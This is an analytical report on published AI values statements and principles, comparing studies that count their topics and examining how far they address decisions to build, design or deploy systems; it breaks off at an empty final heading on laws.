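# Values statements published by AI organisations: what they cover and what they leave out

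## What a values statement is and who publishes them

A values statement is a public document in which an organisation sets out the principles it says guide its work on artificial intelligence (AI). Most are short, and most are lists. Companies, universities, professional societies, non-profits and governments publish them under names such as principles, charter, code, declaration, guidelines and tenets. Readers can infer very little from the name about how binding the text is.

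In 2018, for example, Google listed seven objectives for its AI applications, including avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. It also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons. The second list consists of prohibited-use clauses, which are sentences naming an application the organisation says it will not pursue or permit.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, has a code of ethics that covers all computing work and mentions machine learning only briefly. The code binds individuals more than organisations, setting out what each "computing professional" should do (ACM, 2018). The ACM can take action against members who break it, a power that most publishers of values statements lack.

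The standard example from a non-profit is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23. The institute does not build AI, so the principles are for the whole field. Many of them have the AI system as their grammatical subject ("AI systems should be safe and secure"), which leaves open who is at fault if a system is unsafe or insecure.

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), an early collection of these statements, grouped 27 sets of principles by publisher, leaving out technical standards. Thirteen came from academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations, ten from industry and four from governments. Some of these classifications are debatable. The paper lists OpenAI under industry, with a footnote saying that it called itself a non-profit, and lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association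 for technology companies, with the academics and non-profits. Any finding that companies stress one thing and non-profits another depends a little on how such organisations are classified.

### Documents that look similar

A values statement describes what an organisation stands for, and is easily confused with a set of rules for how an AI model behaves. OpenAI added to the confusion in 2026 by publishing a five-item list of each kind. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), written by its chief executive and published in April, names five principles for the company: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In October OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its model GPT, around five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty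 and transparency, human agency, and care. The April list covers what OpenAI does, including why it buys so much computing power, while the October list covers how GPT responds to requests. The Model Spec therefore doesn't settle company decisions such as whom to sell GPT to.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, a 79-page text from January 2026, sets rules for a model, as the Model Spec does. Such rules are weak evidence about whom the model's maker will supply. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026), shows why this matters. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and acknowledged that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons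 and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. Abiri argues that the limits that counted in that dispute were in the contract and that the constitution played no role. He puts this somewhat more strongly than Anthropic did, since the company had told TIME only that military models "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

A frontier safety framework can also be mistaken for a values statement. It is a company document that ties tests of the company's most capable models to required safeguards and, sometimes, to stop conditions. A stop condition is a stated circumstance in which the organisation says it will not deploy a system, will not develop it further, or will withdraw it. Google announced new versions of its principles and its framework in the same February 2025 post, *Responsible AI*, but they remain separate texts. Google explains in *Our AI Principles* that the principles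 "inform" the framework. Even if the principles contain no stop condition, Google might have put one in the framework.

The division of labour is not perfect, since a values statement can also contain a stop condition. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, a civil-society text from 2018, requires an institution to terminate an AI system once humans can no longer control it.

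### A short chronology

In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit that would try to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, free of any need to make money. The announcement is a launch notice and contains no list of values. The Asilomar principles came out of a conference that CSER (2017), a research centre at Cambridge, places in early January 2017. The Future of Life Institute's own page for the principles is dated August. More than 5,700 people have signed them.

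The dates in the collection by Zeng and colleagues suggest that the wave of statements usually placed in 2018 and 2019 was well under way by 2017. Of the 27 texts, two are from 2016, thirteen from 2017 and twelve from 2018. Companies published somewhat later than other organisations. Six of the ten industry texts date from 2018, including Google's principles and OpenAI's Charter. In the Charter, OpenAI undertook to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to first building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In the same year, ACM replaced a code it had last updated in 1992. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its own AI principles.

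Many of the later statements revised earlier ones. ACM's policy committees updated a 2017 statement on algorithms in 2022. Google's February 2025 revision removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar list had allowed for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) so long as it served all of humanity, but in 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe, and strong public support. OpenAI published five principles in April 2026, which Euronews (2026) compared with its 2018 Charter. By June, OpenAI (2026) had listed the same five first in its public policy agenda, before its positions on state safety laws, teenage users and the electricity bills of data centres.

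### To build, to design, to deploy

Suppose a company is able to make a tool that compares faces caught on police cameras with a database of photographs.

The decision to build is whether to make the tool at all. Design decisions are about how to make it, including which photographs to train it on, how many false matches to tolerate, how accurate it must be for each group of people, and whether to show the officer the system's confidence level. Deployment decisions are about whether, when, to whom and for what purpose the company releases, sells or uses the tool. For example, the company might sell it to a city police force but not to a secret police force, and allow searches after a robbery but not live scanning of a protest march. If the company's own guards use the tool at the office door, that also counts as deployment, even if no one outside the company has bought it.

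Values statements often mix these decisions together, and their wording can mislead. In Google's 2018 principles, the one on unfair bias concerns design, because it bears on the face matcher's error rates. The principles address deployment through a set of factors for judging likely uses: how close a technology is to a harmful use, whether others already offer it, how large its effects would be, and whether Google is supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom system. On those factors, a general image-comparison service that a police force rents might pass where a matcher made to the force's order would not. The prohibited-use clauses open with a promise that Google "will not design or deploy" certain things. Despite the word "design", this is a decision about building, because refusing to design something means refusing to make it. The promise may not cover the face matcher, since Google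 ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and a police camera in a town square may well violate none.

The ACM code is similarly ambiguous. One of its principles says clearly that a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment in use, "or it should not be deployed". Another, on security, says that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be "to not implement the system". Programmers use "implement" to mean writing the code, while managers use it to mean putting something into effect. The principle could therefore leave room for not building the face matcher at all, or only for not switching it on. Because the principle as a whole is about designing and implementing secure systems, it favours the programmers' reading, but careful readers could still disagree.

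ACM's *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (lead authors Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) comes closer to the police case. It asks that designers have explicit authorisation "to build and deploy" a system and that the people affected regard those designers as legitimate. The deploying body should have a process for deciding when to design and deploy and, when problems appear, should write down the circumstances in which it would suspend or end the use. The statement also asks for solutions in proportion to the problem, and suggests, for example, rejecting public video surveillance for a simple prediction task. It does not ask for a ban on face recognition, although Biometric Update's *ACM adds to its list of principles on responsible algorithmic systems* recalls that ACM's US policy committee had pushed for one.

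A footnote in the same statement mentions face recognition that operators use on a wider or different population than the one in its training data. This case shows how decisions about design and use affect each other. A police force that points its cameras at a new neighbourhood can change the matcher's error rates without anybody changing the design. If engineers make the matcher equally accurate for everyone, they remove one objection to it but also make it better at following people, which may have been the more serious objection.

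An organisation can also claim an obligation to build, stating or implying that it ought to develop AI and would do wrong by holding back. The maker of the face matcher would be claiming one if it wrote that kidnapped children will stay missing unless it finishes the product. That is a stronger claim than that the product would be useful, since there are plenty of useful things that nobody has a duty to make. Often, though, a values statement does not discuss the decision to build. The first of Google's current principles begins "We develop AI that assists", and the rest is about how. The company may think the question is already settled, or it may think that a list of principles is the wrong place to discuss it.

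### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have studied these documents in several ways, and a result from one method often cannot answer a question that belongs to another.

Some researchers study values statements by coding them, which means assigning passages to categories by written rules. The list of categories and rules is called the codebook. Counting the results lets researchers compare dozens of texts at once. Zeng and colleagues did this by computer, using ten topics such as privacy, fairness and safety, a set of keywords for each, and an automatic search for words of similar meaning. They counted a text as covering a topic if any of these words appeared even once. They acknowledge that this can mislead, since "race" refers to competition in the Asilomar principles and discrimination in a trade union's list. More importantly for this report, a count misses any subject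 that has no category in the codebook. None of the ten topics was whether to build a system or whether to deploy it, so a text could discuss either question at length without being counted as covering that topic.

Frame analysis can pick up some of what a count misses. It is a close study of what a text presents as the problem, the solution and the people entitled to decide. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark applied it to AI ethics statements in 2019. A frame analyst might notice that every remedy a company offers for a poor face-matching system is a way to improve the system. The method suits a small number of texts and depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Close reading of the reasons companies give for building AI has the same limits, and the stated reasons may not be the actual ones.

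Comparing versions of a text gives firmer facts, though narrow ones. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's founding post on the day of the launch. In that copy, the founders wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own site, the sentence now ends "as possible". The two copies do not show when someone removed "safely" or whether that person meant anything by it. The programmer Simon Willison used better evidence, OpenAI's tax filings, which restate its mission each year and so at least date the changes.

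Reviews of frontier safety frameworks can establish whether a company has written down a stop condition and how precise it is, but not whether the company would obey it.

That requires evidence from people or events. In an experiment, researchers can show a code of ethics to some developers and not to others, then compare their choices. This isolates the effect of the text, but the choices are usually hypothetical. Interviews get closer to real decisions inside companies, but they depend on what employees remember and are willing to admit. Case reports and audits compare a promise with what the organisation did once keeping it became expensive, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense. They offer the most direct check on ethics washing, which is the use of ethical language for reputation without accepting a constraint. However, the known cases are not a representative sample,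 because a broken promise can make the news, while a company that quietly decides not to sell its face matcher to the police may leave no public trace.

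## Counting studies: which topics appear and which are missing

Researchers who count the topics in values statements consistently find transparency, fairness, privacy, safety and accountability among the most common, whether the sample has 22 documents or 200. Their results differ far more on which topics are rare, partly because of how the researchers categorised topics rather than what organisations wrote.

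### The topics most documents share

Later researchers have relied heavily on an early count by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who gathered 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. They searched by hand because academic databases do not index texts of this kind. They found 27 documents through web pages that collect links, 28 through Google searches for phrases such as "ethical AI", 17 in the references of those documents, and 12 by watching for new releases until 23 April 2019.

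One researcher tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped the tags by meaning into eleven values. None of the eleven appears in all 84 documents. Transparency appears in 73, more than any other value, and five values appear in more than half.

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, used a smaller sample of 22 prominent guidelines and a stricter rule. He counted an issue only if the document gave it at least one paragraph, though he relaxed this for texts so short that they contain only brief mentions. The table compares the two counts, matching the categories as closely as their labels allow.

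| Value counted by Jobin and colleagues | Share of 84 documents | Nearest issue counted by Hagendorff | Share of 22 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | Transparency, openness | 73% |
| Justice and fairness | 81% | Fairness, non-discrimination, justice | 82% |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 71% | Safety, cybersecurity | 73% |
| Responsibility | 71% | Accountability | 77% |
| Privacy | 56% | Privacy protection | 82% |
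| Beneficence (doing good) | 49% | Common good, sustainability, well-being | 73% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 40% | Human autonomy | 32% |
| Trust | 33% | No equivalent | |
| Sustainability | 17% | Hidden costs, including energy and resources | 9% |
| Dignity | 15% | No equivalent | |
| Solidarity | 7% | Solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion | 50% |

Solidarity is the rarest value in Jobin and colleagues' count but appears in half the documents in Hagendorff's. Much of that gap probably comes from the word "inclusion", which Jobin and colleagues filed under justice and Hagendorff put with solidarity. Transparency is less common in Hagendorff's count for a similar reason, since Hagendorff counted explainability as a separate issue (ten documents) and Jobin and colleagues did not.

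The difference over privacy more likely comes from the samples. Hagendorff picked texts meant to cover the whole field, and such texts will seldom omit privacy. The larger sample includes narrower documents, such as a statement on AI in radiology and a paper on preventing discrimination.

The agreement at the top of the table is also weaker evidence than it looks. Eighteen of Hagendorff's 22 guidelines are among the 84 that Jobin and colleagues had already read, so the second count is only partly independent of the first. Both counts also include several documents from the same publisher. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, supplied three of the 84 documents and four of the 22. Microsoft, IBM and Intel each appear twice among the 84. A single-page corporate list and a long parliamentary report each count as one document.

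Still, the short list holds up well enough across different samples and categories to be believable. Fjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 36 documents under eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. Corrêa and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, examined 200 documents and found at least 17 recurring principles. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, identified 25 topics across 112 documents. The most prominent was social responsibility, followed by transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability.

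The number of principles a study finds therefore depends partly on how researchers separate one principle from another. Some version of fairness, privacy and transparency will probably rank near the top in any sample from those years.

### What the same word covers

A mark in a table shows that an idea appeared but very little about what the organisation meant by it. Jobin and colleagues were careful to read the passages as well as count them.

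Among the documents studied, those endorsing transparency called for organisations to disclose different things, including source code, the use of data, the limits of a system and investments in AI. Data-protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits as a means to transparency, while technical solutions came mostly from companies. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that named a responsible party variously chose developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry". The documents also differed on whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is.

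Beneficence had a similar problem. Companies tended to write about benefits to customers, whereas other documents said AI should benefit humanity, society, the planet or "all sentient creatures". The 33% for trust includes several documents, especially from companies, that called for more public trust in AI, and one that explicitly warned against trusting it too much.

Popular values can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that many documents recommend ever larger and more diverse datasets to counter bias, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. Making the police face matcher equally accurate for everyone, for example, may require many more photographs of people missing from its training data, and those people may not want a police supplier to have their pictures. A company can list fairness and privacy in its values statement and be counted as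 covering both without ever explaining which would take priority in a conflict.

Even when a document names a topic outright, coders have to decide whether the text covers it. One of Google's seven objectives in 2018 was to be accountable to people, but in the table in Hagendorff's 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Google has a mark for human oversight and none for accountability. This is defensible, because Google's text under the accountability objective is about feedback, explanations, appeals and human control of the technology, and it names nobody who would answer for a failure. But Zeng and colleagues' keyword search would probably have counted Google as covering accountability, and many human coders would have too.

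A topic can also count as covered when a document dismisses it. Schiff and colleagues noticed that documents discussing AGI and existential threats mostly argued that these concerns were uncertain or unrealistic and should not be a current priority. Under their scoring, a document with a whole section dismissing concerns about AGI can get the same score as one with a whole section raising them.

Software can group words by how they occur together, so researchers don't need to list topics in advance. Gornet and colleagues (2024) analysed 436 charters and manifestos by computer and separated three vocabularies. This approach helps with the problem of missing categories and makes a very large sample manageable, but a person still has to look at each group of words and work out what the organisations meant by them.

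### Governments, non-profits and companies

Most of these studies pooled their documents to look for common ground, but Schiff and colleagues looked for differences. Their count is the most useful for judging whether companies' values statements differ from those of other organisations.

The review covers 112 documents, selected from 224 candidates. They came from 25 countries, were dated between January 2016 and July 2019, and were either in English or had a usable translation. Governments and intergovernmental bodies wrote 54 of them, and the private sector, mostly companies, wrote 26. The review classed the remaining 32 as NGO documents, a broad category that includes professional associations, advocacy groups and universities, even public ones.

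Each document received a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each of the 25 topics. A topic scored 0 if it was absent and 1 if the document mentioned it only in passing. It scored 2 if it had its own section or principle, or if the document did at least two of three things: define it, explain why it mattered, or make recommendations about it. These criteria were applied relative to the document's length, so a clear one-sentence principle in a one-page code could score 2.

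Two people coded each document separately, and one of them was the same person throughout, which kept the coding consistent between pairs. The pairs spent more than 40 hours in total settling their differences. They deliberately interpreted the text literally. For example, a sentence about AI harming some groups more than others counted towards inequality, but it counted towards vulnerable populations only if it named such a group.

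| | Public sector | NGO sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |
| Average number of topics, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score across all 25 topics | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |

On average, the private documents covered about three and a half fewer topics than the NGO documents and four and a half fewer than the public ones. Their average was roughly one standard deviation below the average for the whole collection, a large difference for data like these.

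The last row of the table, which Schiff and colleagues call depth, includes zeros for absent topics, so a document that covers few topics gets a low score even if it treats each of them thoroughly. When they left the absent topics out, the three sectors scored close together, at around 1.5 to 1.63. Working backwards from the averages in the table puts the private documents at about 1.6, between the other two. Companies therefore covered fewer topics but treated those they covered about as fully as the other sectors did. This result, which appears in a footnote, is a better guide than the main text's suggestion that companies may be engaging with ethics more superficially.

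Length is an obvious possible explanation for the gap in the number of topics, since the private documents were about a third as long as the others. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that it could account for some of their findings. Their regressions relate the number of topics to one factor at a time, so they cannot separate the effect of company authorship from that of document length.

Hagendorff's table lists each guideline's word count and the number of issues it covers, which allows a rough check of whether longer documents cover more. The Asilomar principles cover 12 issues in 646 words, and the *Beijing AI Principles*, which the Chinese science ministry backed, cover 13 in 766. Google's principles cover six issues in 882 words, and IBM's guideline also covers six, in 4,488 words. These texts are too few to settle the question, but they show that a short document can cover more issues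 than a much longer one.

Hagendorff found a smaller gap between sectors than Schiff and colleagues did, at least partly because he counted two texts from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) as industry guidelines. The IEEE is a professional body, which Schiff and colleagues would have grouped with the NGOs. Its two texts were among the broadest Hagendorff read, covering 14 and 18 issues, and the longer one runs to more than 100,000 words. His eight industry texts covered 9.1 issues on average, and those from science covered 10.8. Without the IEEE texts, the industry average falls to 6.8, with Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and IBM each covering six issues, and the gap between industry and science grows from under two issues to about four.

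So the gap is probably real and not only a matter of length, but it is not necessarily a fault. Many of the public documents were national AI strategies, and a government writing one can hardly avoid jobs and economic growth, the two subjects on which the public sector stood out most. A software company might reasonably feel it has nothing useful to add about national unemployment. Schiff and colleagues make the same point in terms of what each kind of organisation believes it is responsible for, though they wonder whether companies define their responsibilities too conveniently.

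The NGOs paid more attention than companies to accountability, misuse, misinformation and explainability. Social responsibility and trust ranked higher among companies' topics than among those of the other sectors. Companies also emphasised bias, consent and transparency, which Schiff and colleagues suspect is partly because companies can offer technical fixes for them. Similarly, Jobin and colleagues noticed that companies wrote about fairness and unwanted bias considerably more often than about discrimination, a term that also refers to a legal wrong.

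The sectors differed more in outside participation and discussion of specific laws than in the number of topics they covered. About three-quarters of the private-sector documents came from a single organisation or a small closed group, while about three-quarters of the public-sector documents involved at least some outside participation, and half involved a great deal. More than half of the public-sector documents discussed in detail how a particular law applied to AI, compared with one in three from NGOs and one in five from the private sector.

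These figures also need some caution, because the coders relied on the information in each document about how it was produced and did not ask the organisations. A 14-page document has less room than a 46-page one to describe workshops. But it seems unlikely that many companies held large public consultations and did not mention them.

### What the documents leave out

Schiff and colleagues found that the topics with the least coverage were cultural sensitivity, AGI and existential threats, psychological impacts, misinformation, human–human interaction, and human–robot relationships. The low coverage of human–robot relationships is partly an effect of the sample, which excluded documents that were mainly about robots.

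The least common topics in Hagendorff's table are different, largely because he used different categories. Only two of his 22 guidelines discussed cultural differences in AI design, and only two discussed hidden burdens such as energy use and low-paid data labelling. Three discussed protection for whistleblowers, and four discussed certification for AI products. Cultural difference is rare in both studies despite their different samples, so its omission is one of the safer findings. The omission of AI's environmental impact is another, since few of the documents Jobin and colleagues read mentioned sustainability. They also found no documents from African or South American countries, except through those countries' participation in international bodies, so the lack of attention to culture may be related to who wrote the documents.

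Hagendorff also listed topics outside his table that he noticed were missing while reading the guidelines. Hardly any covered political abuse of AI, such as automated propaganda or election fraud. None mentioned companies funding university research on AI, and none examined in detail where algorithmic decisions are better or worse than human ones. This last omission is a problem for anyone deciding whether to deploy a system. For a police force considering a face matcher, among the first things to find out would be whether it makes fewer mistakes than an officer with a book of photographs.

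He acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that his choice of documents had shaped it. He also thought some omissions were justified, including those of AGI and machine consciousness, which he regarded as "purely speculative". But he added that guidelines could still discuss AGI as a possible case for prohibiting certain lines of research. This is one of the few places in the counting studies where someone proposes that a values statement might address whether to build a technology at all.

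His list is wrong about AGI, though. He writes that the guidelines do not discuss it, but two of the 22 clearly do. OpenAI's Charter is almost entirely about AGI, and the Asilomar principles include several on superintelligence and one on catastrophic and existential risks. His table had no row for AGI, so he had no count to check his impression against. The reasons for leaving AGI out have not held up well either, as the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition suggests.

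The Charter also shows that the number of issues a document covers reveals little about what its publisher commits to. It covers four issues, the fewest of any document in Hagendorff's sample, but it includes OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. Few of the other 21 guidelines are as specific about when their publisher would stop doing something. None of the 22 issues was a natural category for this promise.

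The rarest subjects are especially likely to go uncounted, because researchers build a codebook partly by noting what comes up in the documents, and they drop categories they cannot code reliably. Schiff and colleagues considered recording whether each organisation planned to monitor or evaluate what it did, but found such discussion overwhelmingly absent. They also found decisions about funding and developing projects too rare and too vague to code. Those decisions matter a good deal to this report, since choosing which projects to fund comes close to deciding whether to build, but the study left them out because the documents contained so little about them. Schiff and colleagues reported this and remarked that the absence might itself be a finding.

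Counting topics cannot show why an organisation left one out. A phone company whose principles omit machine consciousness has probably never considered it. A company that omits military uses while bidding for a defence contract may have spent weeks deciding to leave them out. A third company may have a detailed policy on military sales in another document, which the researchers did not collect. All three would score 0 for the missing topic. Schiff and colleagues suggest interviewing the people who write these documents, which would help, although people with something to hide about an omission are presumably less likely to agree.

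### How many companies publish principles now

Most of these findings come from old samples. Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting documents in April 2019 and Schiff and colleagues in July 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Misinformation may well have risen from near the bottom of the ranking since then, and the psychological effects of talking to machines may have too. More recent large counts mainly cover which companies publish principles and what they disclose about applying them, with less detail on individual topics.

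The best series comes from the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that scores large companies on their social performance. Its *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that 33 of the technology companies it assessed had public AI principles in 2021, 52 in September 2023, and 71 out of 200 a year later. The Alliance's undated *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* gives a slightly higher share, 38%. By either figure, well over half of the world's most influential technology companies had not published their own principles that met the Alliance's definition.

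According to Wikirate, a public database that hosts the figures, a company counts in the 2026 edition only if it wrote the principles itself and applies them to the whole group. Adopting the OECD's principles or including a passage in an annual report is not enough. The Alliance also reads only what companies publish in English. These rules will tend to make the count low, particularly for companies that work mainly in other languages.

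Part of the growth from 33 companies to 71 comes from a larger sample, because the 2021 edition covered only 150 companies, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's announcement of the *2021 Digital Inclusion Benchmark*. The share of companies with principles rose less sharply, from 22% in 2021 to about 36% in 2024. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour* also shows growth among the 100 companies in the first benchmark. Fourteen of them had principles at the start and 15 by the second edition, and the number later rose by another 14.

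The Alliance gives investors some credit. In September 2022 it brought together a coalition of them to press 44 companies to publish principles, and 19 did so for the first time within about a year and a half. Some companies acknowledged that the pressure had prompted or hastened their decision. The size of the effect is hard to judge, however, because ChatGPT appeared two months after the campaign began, and many companies might have wanted a statement on AI ethics to point to even without pressure from investors.

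The 2026 edition of the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark* finds that most companies emphasise transparency and accountability in their principles, much as they did in 2019. Only 24 of the 200 companies meet its expectations on AI governance, and few identify who oversees the risks or explain how the principles apply at each stage of a system's life. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation found similar gaps in a much larger study of disclosures by 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, the study found that governance, impact assessment and protections for workers were uneven while companies were adopting AI faster.

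The Alliance also reports that the share of published principles mentioning human rights fell from 60% to 53% as more companies published principles. If the 60% refers to 2023, the number of companies mentioning human rights grew from about 31 to about 38, although the Alliance describes this group as having shrunk. The newcomers were less likely to mention human rights than the companies that had published before them.

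## Counting studies: how much concerns design and how much deployment

Fairness, privacy and the other common topics can concern both design and deployment. A sentence about fairness might be about the photographs used to train a face matcher or the police forces that can buy it, and a coder who records only "fairness" doesn't capture which. A few researchers have looked at decisions more directly and found plenty about algorithms and much less about the businesses behind them, but none measured how much of the values statements concerns whether to deploy a system.

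### Business decisions in 47 guidelines

In *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (2022), Attard-Frost, De los Ríos and Walters reviewed 47 guidelines from governments, intergovernmental organisations, companies, civil society and mixed groups. They concluded that the guidelines concentrate on algorithmic decision-making and that the political and economic side of the AI business is "greatly underrepresented".

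Attard-Frost (2022), a summary of the review with the same title, mentions that Google fired two researchers on its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. A guideline about data and model design does not cover such firings, even though losing these researchers could affect every model the company makes afterwards.

The review defines AI business practices as the repeated political and economic behaviour involved in the "organized resourcing, design, development, deployment, and use" of a system. This includes hiring, marketing, sales and investment, so it covers both design and deployment. For example, recruiting the engineers who make the face matcher and selling it to a police force are both business practices. A shortage of text about business practices therefore does not necessarily mean a shortage of text about deployment.

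The researchers took four principles that guidelines usually apply to algorithms and looked for passages that applied them to businesses. They found 11 themes.

| Principle, applied to the business | Themes |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Open innovation; market fairness; bias and diversity in professional practices |
| Accountability | Public perception; internal oversight; external oversight |
| Sustainability | Sustainable development; management and distribution of benefits and harms |
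| Transparency | Scope of explanations; transparent practices and cultures; documentation, disclosure and selective transparency |

None of the 11 themes is specifically about releasing a product or turning away a customer. Internal oversight comes closest, since it includes review boards and impact assessments, and a board might block a sale. But an organisation can recommend a review board without saying what the board should refuse. Open innovation is, if anything, about building more, since it involves sharing data and intellectual property so that businesses can develop new products.

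The lack of a theme about release is only modest evidence that guidelines rarely treat release as a separate subject, because the researchers started from four principles and would have filed a passage about refusing a sale under one of them, probably the management of harms. Thematic analysis also groups passages by subject without necessarily measuring how much space they take up. "Greatly underrepresented" is partly a judgement about how much coverage there ought to be, and someone who thinks hiring and competition belong in company law could accept the findings and reject the judgement. Still, the finding fits with the trouble Schiff and colleagues had in coding decisions about funding and projects.

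Attard-Frost highlights four harmful practices. The one relevant to the decision to build is basing business decisions on speculative social and economic benefits, without evidence. The other three are ethics washing to gain a competitive edge, unsustainable extraction of value, and selective openness. The remedies proposed in the summary include extending impact assessments from algorithms to business decisions. The maker of the face matcher would then have to assess its plan to sell to the police as well as the matcher's error rates.

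Guidelines may contain more about deployment than a list of themes suggests, because advice on it can appear under other headings. In *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, Ryan and Stahl (2021) compiled instructions for people who develop or use AI from 91 sets of guidelines, 82 of them from Jobin and colleagues' collection. They arranged the instructions under the same eleven values that Jobin and colleagues had counted. Under transparency, in a passage on interpretability, they report advice to reconsider using "black-box" AI, meaning systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, in high-stakes areas such as medicine, welfare and criminal justice. This advice concerns whether to deploy a system, but a count by value would record it as transparency.

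Ryan and Stahl also use "AI organisations" to cover both those that develop AI and those that use it. Many of the instructions therefore apply equally to the company that makes the face matcher and the police force that buys it, although the two have different decisions to make.

### Tools sorted by stage

To separate design decisions from deployment decisions, researchers need categories based on project stage. Two teams have used such categories to review tools for responsible AI, which are the checklists, software and procedures meant to turn principles into practice.

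In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) reviewed 425 sources and placed the tools they found in a grid, with five principles as rows and seven stages as columns, running from the business case through design, data, building and testing to deployment and monitoring. The grid was fullest at the testing stage for explicability, the principle that people should be able to understand a system. The deployment column was "very sparsely populated".

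They took the mostly empty column as a sign that few people had worked on how individuals and groups interact with a system once it is running. That gap concerns how to deploy a system well more than whether to deploy it. One tool they placed in the column, a set of questions from the AI Now Institute, comes close to addressing whether to deploy. It is meant for policy and legal advocates to use when an authority is considering an automated system for a public service. But these advocates work outside the company that makes the system, and they can object to a deployment but usually cannot stop it.

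Morley and colleagues' method of choosing sources probably made the column emptier. They checked whether machine-learning developers could act on each search result. Developers seldom decide whether their employer sells a product, so a tool for making that decision would have been unlikely to be included in the grid.

The grid does include the decision to build. The team translated each principle into requirements, adapting a list from the European Commission's 2019 guidelines. One requirement under beneficence is that a system must have a clear purpose linked to a clear benefit, and not be built for the sake of it. Almost all the tools for beneficence belonged to the earliest stages, when a company could still act on that requirement easily. Morley and colleagues also warn that a team might write ethical principles into the business case but lose them during coding, before the system is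 deployed.

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, did a larger review of the same kind, covering 226 tools and nine stages. The percentages below are for the 82 tools whose makers offered some evidence of having checked them, even if only a hypothetical case study. The last column matches the stages to the decisions defined earlier in this report and is not part of their study.

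| Stage | Share of the 82 tools | Nearest decision |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | 17.1% | Decision to build |
| Problem formulation | 32.9% | Design |
| Data collection | 50.0% | Design |
| Data processing | 53.7% | Design |
| Statistical modelling | 59.8% | Design |
| Testing | 47.6% | Design |
| Validation | 51.2% | Design, or whether to deploy |
| Deployment | 23.2% | How to deploy |
| Monitoring | 26.8% | How to deploy, or whether to continue |

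The shares add up to far more than 100% because most tools address several stages. Calculating from the percentages gives 297 stage labels across the 82 tools, 19 of them for deployment. So 23% of the tools address deployment, but only 6% of the labels are for it. Both figures are correct, but the second makes deployment look more neglected.

The validation row is harder to classify. Kuehnert and colleagues define deployment as fitting the model into a larger decision system, which is about how to deploy. They define validation as checking whether performance meets the criteria or thresholds "necessary for deployment", and such a check is one way to decide whether to deploy. A police force that refused to deploy a face matcher because it produced too many false matches would be making that decision at the validation stage, which half the tools address.

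Tools for deciding whether to deploy are scarce or fairly common, depending on which row of the table is counted. The lower count is probably more accurate, because the study defines validation as checking how well a system performs and whether it meets ethical and regulatory standards. A highly accurate and unbiased face-matching system might pass every such check and still be a terrible thing to sell to a secret police force.

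The study's figures on roles support this. Developers were among the intended users of 78.0% of the tools. Organisational leaders, who usually decide what to release and to whom, were among the intended users of only 18.3%, and communities affected by a system were among those of 9.8%. Only one of the 82 tools, Microsoft's Community Jury, involves those communities at the value proposition stage, when they could still argue that nobody needs the system.

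Tools are only a proxy for values statements, and in some ways a poor one. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded high-level guidance, such as "organizations should consider fairness". Much of the typical values statement is written at that level, so they would have excluded it too.

Some commitments also need tools more than others. A company that promises to reduce bias needs a way to measure it, and researchers have written a lot of software for that. Keeping a promise not to sell to secret police mostly requires knowing who the customers are and being willing to lose money. Values statements can therefore contain many promises about deployment even when there are few tools for it.

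### Laws show a different pattern

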